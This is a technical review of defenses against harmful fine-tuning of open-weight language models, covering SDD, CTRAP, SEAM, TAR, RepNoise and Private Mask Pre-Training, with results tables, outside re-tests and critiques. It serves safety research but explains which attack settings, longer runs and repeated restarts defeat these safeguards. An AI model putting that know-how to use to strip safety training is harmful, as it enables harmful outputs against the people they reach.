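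More importantly, the theorem has no condition about mismatched answers, so it would also apply to a model without SDD. It shows only that a loss of general ability is possible. The claim that SDD causes this loss depends on the informal argument and the experiments.

### Harmfulness after small attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SDD on Llama2-7B, which was only pre-trained, and on its chat version, which Meta also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The paper names AdvBench as the source of its harmful training data but doesn't state the attack's learning rate or number of steps.

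The table shows the harmfulness score, which is an average on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by the harmfulness rate, which is the percentage of answers that scored 5. SimPO is a general method for training a model on preferred answers, used here for safety training.

| Model | Defense | Before attack | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | None | 3.17 / 26.7 | 3.97 / 56.7 | 3.63 / 46.7 | 3.38 / 43.3 |
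| Llama2-7B | SDD | 2.39 / 15.1 | 2.66 / 15.1 | 2.67 / 21.2 | 2.97 / 18.1 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | None | 1.06 / 0.3 | 3.58 / 50.0 | 4.52 / 80.3 | 4.54 / 80.0 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | SimPO | 1.01 / 0 | 1.14 / 3.9 | 1.77 / 12.7 | 3.02 / 34.2 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | TAR | 1.26 / 3.3 | 4.30 / 56.7 | 3.70 / 33.3 | 4.30 / 60.0 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | SDD | 2.14 / 0 | 2.14 / 0 | 2.57 / 0 | 1.57 / 0 |

SDD protected the chat model completely as measured by the rate, but its average score was worse than SimPO's after attacks with 10 and 50 examples and better only with 100. SDD also raised the chat model's score from 1.06 to 2.14 before any attack. Chen and colleagues caution that a rate of zero doesn't mean there were no harmful answers.

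The zeros may also come from a test with very few answers. SDD's average scores on the chat model (2.14, 2.57 and 1.57) are all multiples of one-seventh, which is very unlikely unless the test had seven prompts or a multiple of seven. A model that gave a maximally harmful answer to one prompt in five would have about a 21% chance of giving none in seven. The undefended chat model's rate of 0.3% requires a few hundred answers, so the two rows probably come from tests of different sizes. On the pre-trained model, SDD's rates are consistent with 5, 5, 7 and 6 answers out of 33.

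For larger attacks, the team used a different set of test prompts from BeaverTails. Chen and colleagues report that SDD still worked when the attacker had 20 times as much data as the defender, but they show these results only as a graph. The comparison seems to count 500 examples for the defender and therefore 10,000 for the attacker, which is hard to reconcile with the 8,000 pairs in SDD's training set. They also report that SDD protected two other models, Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) and GLM-3 (six billion), but again show only a graph of harmlessness scores.

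### Was general collapse measured?

Unlike the May 2025 version of CTRAP, the SDD paper includes benchmark results from after an attack. Besides MMLU, the team used OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four possible answers. The honest fine-tuning used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. All values are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Benchmark | No defense | SDD | SDD after honest fine-tuning | SDD after harmful fine-tuning |
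|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MMLU | 38.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama2-7B | OpenBookQA | 31.4 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | MMLU | 46.4 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| Llama2-7B-chat | OpenBookQA | 33.4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 13.8 |

Chen and colleagues measured general collapse. After harmful fine-tuning, the pre-trained model scored close to chance (25%) on MMLU, and the chat model scored only slightly better. The OpenBookQA scores were below chance, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that some scoring methods pick the answer text that the model rates most probable, and a broken model may consistently give higher probability to, for example, short texts.

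The cause of the collapse is less clear, because the table doesn't include an undefended model after the same harmful fine-tuning. A high enough learning rate can ruin any model, and the paper doesn't give the learning rate or the number of examples for this attack. The undefended chat model's high harmfulness scores suggest that it could still write coherent answers after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but those runs may have used different settings.

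The paper also doesn't compare SDD with a model trained on the same 8,000 harmful prompts, at the same learning rate, but with refusals instead of mismatched answers. If that model kept its general ability after an attack, the mismatched answers would be the likely cause of SDD's collapse. SimPO is a partial substitute for this comparison, but the paper doesn't report the SimPO model's general ability after an attack.

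For the attacks with 10, 50 and 100 examples, the only evidence of collapse is the low harmfulness scores. The scores could also be low because the attack failed to stop the model from giving unrelated answers. The paper's sample answers suggest that this sometimes happened. After harmful fine-tuning, the model still gave irrelevant responses to simple harmful prompts, and it failed at harder ones that required more general skill.

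The tests also don't show whether an attacker could find gentler settings that make the model harmful without breaking it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tools for testing defenses that includes its own version of SDD. It searches for such settings by trying 40 configurations of each attack and keeping the most harmful result among those that lower the general score by no more than 10%.

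Both models kept or slightly improved their scores after honest fine-tuning on ShareGPT, which is encouraging, but the test doesn't include an undefended model with the same training for comparison. ShareGPT contains general conversation, so the test also doesn't cover customers with a specialized task or with legitimate data on sensitive subjects.

### Ordinary training instead of a simulated attack

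SDD is much simpler to apply than the other defenses for language models. Each training step needs one ordinary gradient, compared with three for CTRAP and four for SEAM's coupling loss alone. The defender doesn't have to estimate second derivatives or choose the size of a simulated step, a setting to which CTRAP was very sensitive. Minimizing cross-entropy is also stable. The defender needs harmful prompts but no harmful answers, and can add SDD after pre-training, after instruction training or after the final round of safety training.

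But SDD's loss doesn't measure what happens after an attack. Wang and colleagues put the opposition between harmful and general gradients into SEAM's loss, so the defender can watch it develop during training. A low SDD loss means only that the model gives unrelated answers to harmful prompts. Two models could have the same loss even if harmful fine-tuning would badly damage one of them, while the other has only learned to recognize harmful prompts and change the subject, which an attacker could undo without much damage. The defender has to attack the finished model to find out which it is, and if the collapse is too weak, SDD's loss has no term for it that the defender could give more weight.

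The unrelated answers are also a drawback before any attack. Someone who asks a harmful question gets a recipe or a biography with no explanation, while most developers want a clear refusal. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a variant that puts a fixed refusal before each unrelated answer in the training data. It refused explicitly more often and, by harmlessness scores, protected about as well against harmful fine-tuning. They don't report whether its general ability still collapsed. That result would help test their explanation, because the first words an attacker has to train away in this variant are a refusal rather than a good answer.

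## Tests by other researchers and objections to collapse as a defense

Most of the evidence so far comes from each defense's inventors, who also chose the attacks. In 2025 and 2026, other groups tested SOPHON, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, usually alongside several other defenses.

| Method | Tested by | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHON | Hong and colleagues | One image classifier | Accuracy on forbidden pictures rose from 24.8% to 72.9% |
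| SEAM | Kuo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Almost as harmful as the undefended model |
| CTRAP | Zloczower and colleagues | Four chat models | More harmful after every attack |
| CTRAP | *Token Buncher* | Three language models | Harmfulness only 10.1% lower under reinforcement learning |
| SDD | Zloczower and colleagues | Four chat models | More harmful after every attack |
| SDD | Hossain and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Almost as harmful as the undefended models |

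The SOPHON benchmark covers only classifiers, so it has no bearing on SOPHON's diffusion model.

### Longer attacks on CTRAP and SDD

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses, including CTRAP and SDD, to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned every version on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. These attacks ran for more than three times as many steps as the longest ones in CTRAP's own tests. The team measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request.

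Harmfulness rose in all 72 attacks on defended models, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

This result is especially damaging for CTRAP and SDD, because each harmful step in a long attack is supposed to damage the model further. StrongREJECT should score a string of "error" near zero, so the two models were evidently still writing usable harmful answers, though they may have lost some ability.

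On another model, Zephyr-7B-β, CTRAP caused some loss of general ability. At the highest learning rate, general ability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. A model that scores 50% on these benchmarks is still far from collapse. The most severe loss that Zloczower and colleagues describe, to 25.5%, occurred in Qwen3-8B with VAA, a defense designed to preserve refusals. VAA also kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was much less capable than the undefended one from the start.

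The team ran each attack only once and used the same dataset for all of them. They compared several versions of SDD to choose its settings but made no such comparison for CTRAP, using the final result of its training run instead. Since CTRAP is very sensitive to its settings, a better-tuned version might have done better.

### A search for the best attack on SDD

The SDD paper left open whether an attacker could find settings that make the model harmful without breaking it. Hossain and colleagues found such settings. They applied SDD, with its default settings, to three models and used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to measure how much ability the models lost in each attack.

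The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.85 over the malicious attacks. With SDD, the average was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, both for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and for Qwen3-8B. These scores include only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10%, so SDD did not cause the collapse that its inventors measured on Llama2-7B.

### SEAM after fine-tuning on mixed data

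Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model than the Llama-2-7B used in SEAM's main tests. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples and 900 film reviews. The attack succeeded on 73.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 76.6% without a defense. SEAM had done far better in its inventors' own test with mixed data.

The two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Kuo and colleagues used a different model, a different judge and more passes through the data, and they trained SEAM on dialogues from the AI company Anthropic instead of BeaverTails. The difference in data is realistic, because an attacker's data will normally differ from the defender's. Kuo and colleagues report no general ability scores after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much ability the attacked model lost.

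SEAM also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 63.0% before any attack. Attacks that involve no fine-tuning had success rates of up to 96% against SEAM.

### Earlier claims of durability

TAR and RepNoise had already done poorly in wider tests. Zloczower and colleagues report that Xiangyu Qi and others retested both in 2025 with different random seeds, training software, learning-rate schedules, prompt formats and data, which was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests. One of Qi's co-authors was Peter Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models three years earlier. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), even a small change in the learning rate can make RepNoise fail.

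Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model that its developers released. Its highest harmfulness score under any attack was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

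Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, who observed that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Tests by outside researchers supported resistance to only several hundred steps.

Other researchers have trouble testing the newer methods because the developers rarely release protected models. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) lists only RepNoise and TAR as published defenses with public models that offer some resistance. The paper leaves newer methods out of its comparison partly because they lack such models and partly because their own results show that harmful fine-tuning can defeat them. The teams that tested SEAM, CTRAP and SDD had to build the protected models themselves, so mistakes in rebuilding the defenses could explain some of the failures. This is less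 likely for SDD, which failed in two separate tests.

### Starting again from a saved copy

An attacker who holds the weights can replace a collapsed model with a fresh copy and try other settings. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a defense ruins 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 40 attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Hossain and colleagues tried that many configurations for each attack. To keep the attacker's chance below 10%, the defense could let through only about one attempt in 380. Real attackers may do better than this calculation suggests, because they can learn from failed attempts.

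Attackers also already get failed runs, since harsh fine-tuning can ruin an undefended model. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result without limiting how much ability the model lost, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. An attacker would discard that run and keep a better one.

One reply is that failed attempts use up time and computing, so some attackers will give up. This is plausible for attackers with little skill or money, but fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights is cheap enough for academic teams to do hundreds of times in one study.

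The objection is much weaker when the model stays on a provider's servers. The attacker has to pay for each attempt and resubmit the data, and the provider can investigate a customer whose models keep collapsing.

### Attacks the defender did not prepare for

A defender must choose a defense before release, while the attacker can choose an attack afterwards. Preparing for longer attacks doesn't remove this disadvantage. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the attacker can examine the released weights and choose an even longer attack. SOPHON was designed to resist fine-tuning with Adam, but it failed when Adam ran for long enough. CTRAP's inventors tested it only at a low learning rate, and it did little against reinforcement learning, which it doesn't simulate. *Token Buncher* reports that RepNoise did even less under the same attacks, lowering harmfulness by 2.7%.

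An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that a defense tuned to resist a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. They weakened an attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defenses to resist it. After tuning, one of the defenses, Booster, lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, no version of either defense kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models.

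A defender can simulate a wider range of attacks, but this takes more computing and cannot cover every attack. SEAM avoids part of the problem because its loss does not assume a particular attack length or learning rate. However, nothing keeps its gradients opposed during an attack.

Another reply is to combine defenses. The method in *Token Buncher* trains a model to vary its answers to harmful prompts so little that reinforcement learning has few differences to reward. The paper adds SEAM to this method to protect against attackers who first train a model to imitate harmful answers and then switch to reinforcement learning. It reports that these attacks left the model useless. Combining defenses doesn't always help, though. When Kuo and colleagues added their own defense to TAR, the success rate of harmful fine-tuning fell from 50.4% to 43.0%, but adding it to SEAM made no difference.

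Better testing would at least expose the problem before release. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from research on image classifiers, where Nicholas Carlini and others advise doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original test was too short. CTRAP would have failed this check on Llama2-7B, where harmfulness was still rising in the longest attacks.

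### Honest users who set off the trap

This kind of defense reacts to the updates a dataset produces, whatever the user's intentions. A company that wants a model to recognize abusive messages, for example, has to train it on abusive messages. Hossain and colleagues also confirmed that harmless fine-tuning can make models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A defense that reacts to such updates could ruin an honest user's model.

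Models with SEAM, CTRAP and SDD all did well after harmless fine-tuning in the inventors' own tests, but these tests cover only a few datasets. Estimating how often honest users would trigger a collapse would require many real customer datasets, including some on sensitive subjects.

Contaminated data pose a harder problem because a careless customer and an attacker who dilutes harmful data could submit the same dataset. A defense that works only through the weights could not treat them differently.

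An honest user can also restore a saved copy of the model, remove the harmful examples and train again. Retraining costs money, and the user has to realize what went wrong. A provider could help by screening the data and explaining the failure.

A provider could also use a defense that doesn't rely on collapse, such as Antibody. Nguyen and colleagues point out that CTRAP stops harmful fine-tuning by sacrificing the model's general ability, while Antibody strengthens refusals.

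### Models larger than any tested

CTRAP tested models with up to nine billion weights, and SEAM tested models with up to eight billion. Other researchers' tests of the language-model defenses used models with at most eight billion. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are many times larger.

In a preliminary check, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models without defenses on a few dozen harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, but these results don't show whether a collapse defense would work better or worse on a large one.

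A larger model would require more compute from both the developer and the attacker. SEAM needs several gradients per training step, which takes a lot of compute for a very large model, but the developer runs this training only once. The attacker has to fine-tune the model again for every attempt, so a large model would make repeated attempts less attractive. Methods such as LoRA weaken this deterrent because they reduce the compute each attempt needs.

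### Private Mask Pre-Training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, try to make fine-tuning unrewarding without a collapse loss. (None of them worked on SEAM.) Their method, Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP), doesn't require the developer to name a forbidden task or collect examples of it. It has three stages:

1. The developer trains a new network briefly and marks the weights with the largest gradients, 70% of the total by default. Once the selection stops changing, it becomes the mask.
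2. The developer pre-trains the network but updates only the marked weights. The other 30% keep their random starting values, and the network still uses them in its calculations.
3. The developer releases all the weights and keeps the mask secret.

Someone without the mask will normally fine-tune all the weights, including those that pre-training never changed. The marked weights have adapted to the random values of the others, so changing those values disturbs what the network has learned. In the team's plots, the loss rises steeply when all the weights move in a random direction but stays nearly flat when only the marked weights move.

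The theoretical argument is weaker. It approximates the loss on pre-training data after one fine-tuning step as

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_{\text{pre}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{pre}}\cdot g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

where $g$ is the fine-tuning gradient and $H$ is the Hessian of the pre-training loss. The last term represents the damage from moving the unmarked weights, along which the team assumes that the loss curves upward. They conclude that a sufficiently small step raises the loss on average. This doesn't follow, because when $\eta$ is small, the middle term outweighs the last one, and it can lower the loss. If the user simply continued pre-training with all the weights, for example, a small enough step would lower the loss on average.

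The result also concerns loss on the pre-training text, which doesn't show whether an attack succeeded. A model can get worse at predicting that text while it learns the attacker's task, so the evidence for PMP has to come from experiments.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and a model with 1.1 billion weights built like TinyLlama, a small open model. They fine-tuned both on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent for the larger model on four of them, before and after fine-tuning all the weights without the mask:

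| Task | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | PMP, before | PMP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) | 50.7 | 83.1 | 50.8 | 76.0 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 36.8 | 86.5 | 38.7 | 78.2 |
| MNLI (how two sentences are logically related) | 36.8 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 50.6 | 79.4 | 50.7 | 63.8 |

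PMP reduced the gains from fine-tuning but did not remove them. The PMP model gained about 45% as much as the ordinary model on QNLI and nearly 80% as much on the other three tasks. It still gained less than the ordinary model with other learning rates or more passes through the data.

The team concludes that PMP preserves the released model's abilities, but the experiment hardly tests this. Before fine-tuning, both versions did little better than guessing on most of these tasks. The paper's settings imply that pre-training covered only about 160 million tokens, far too few to produce a capable language model.

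The team did not test a harmful task either. Very little fine-tuning can make a safety-trained model stop refusing, so a defense that leaves an attacker with half or more of the usual gain may not preserve the model's refusals.

PMP also deliberately blocks harmless training, so it restricts honest users as much as attackers. A hospital that wants to adapt the model to its records faces the same obstacle, although the freedom to adapt a model is a main reason for releasing its weights. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warned that blocking harmless training gives many people a reason to break a defense.

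The developer can give the mask to approved users, who then update only the marked weights. In the tests, these users did at least as well as users without the mask, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask makes up for only part of the loss. Every approved user also has to keep the mask secret, because anyone with a leaked copy can fine-tune the model the same way. Because the method begins with pre-training, a developer can't add it to an existing model.
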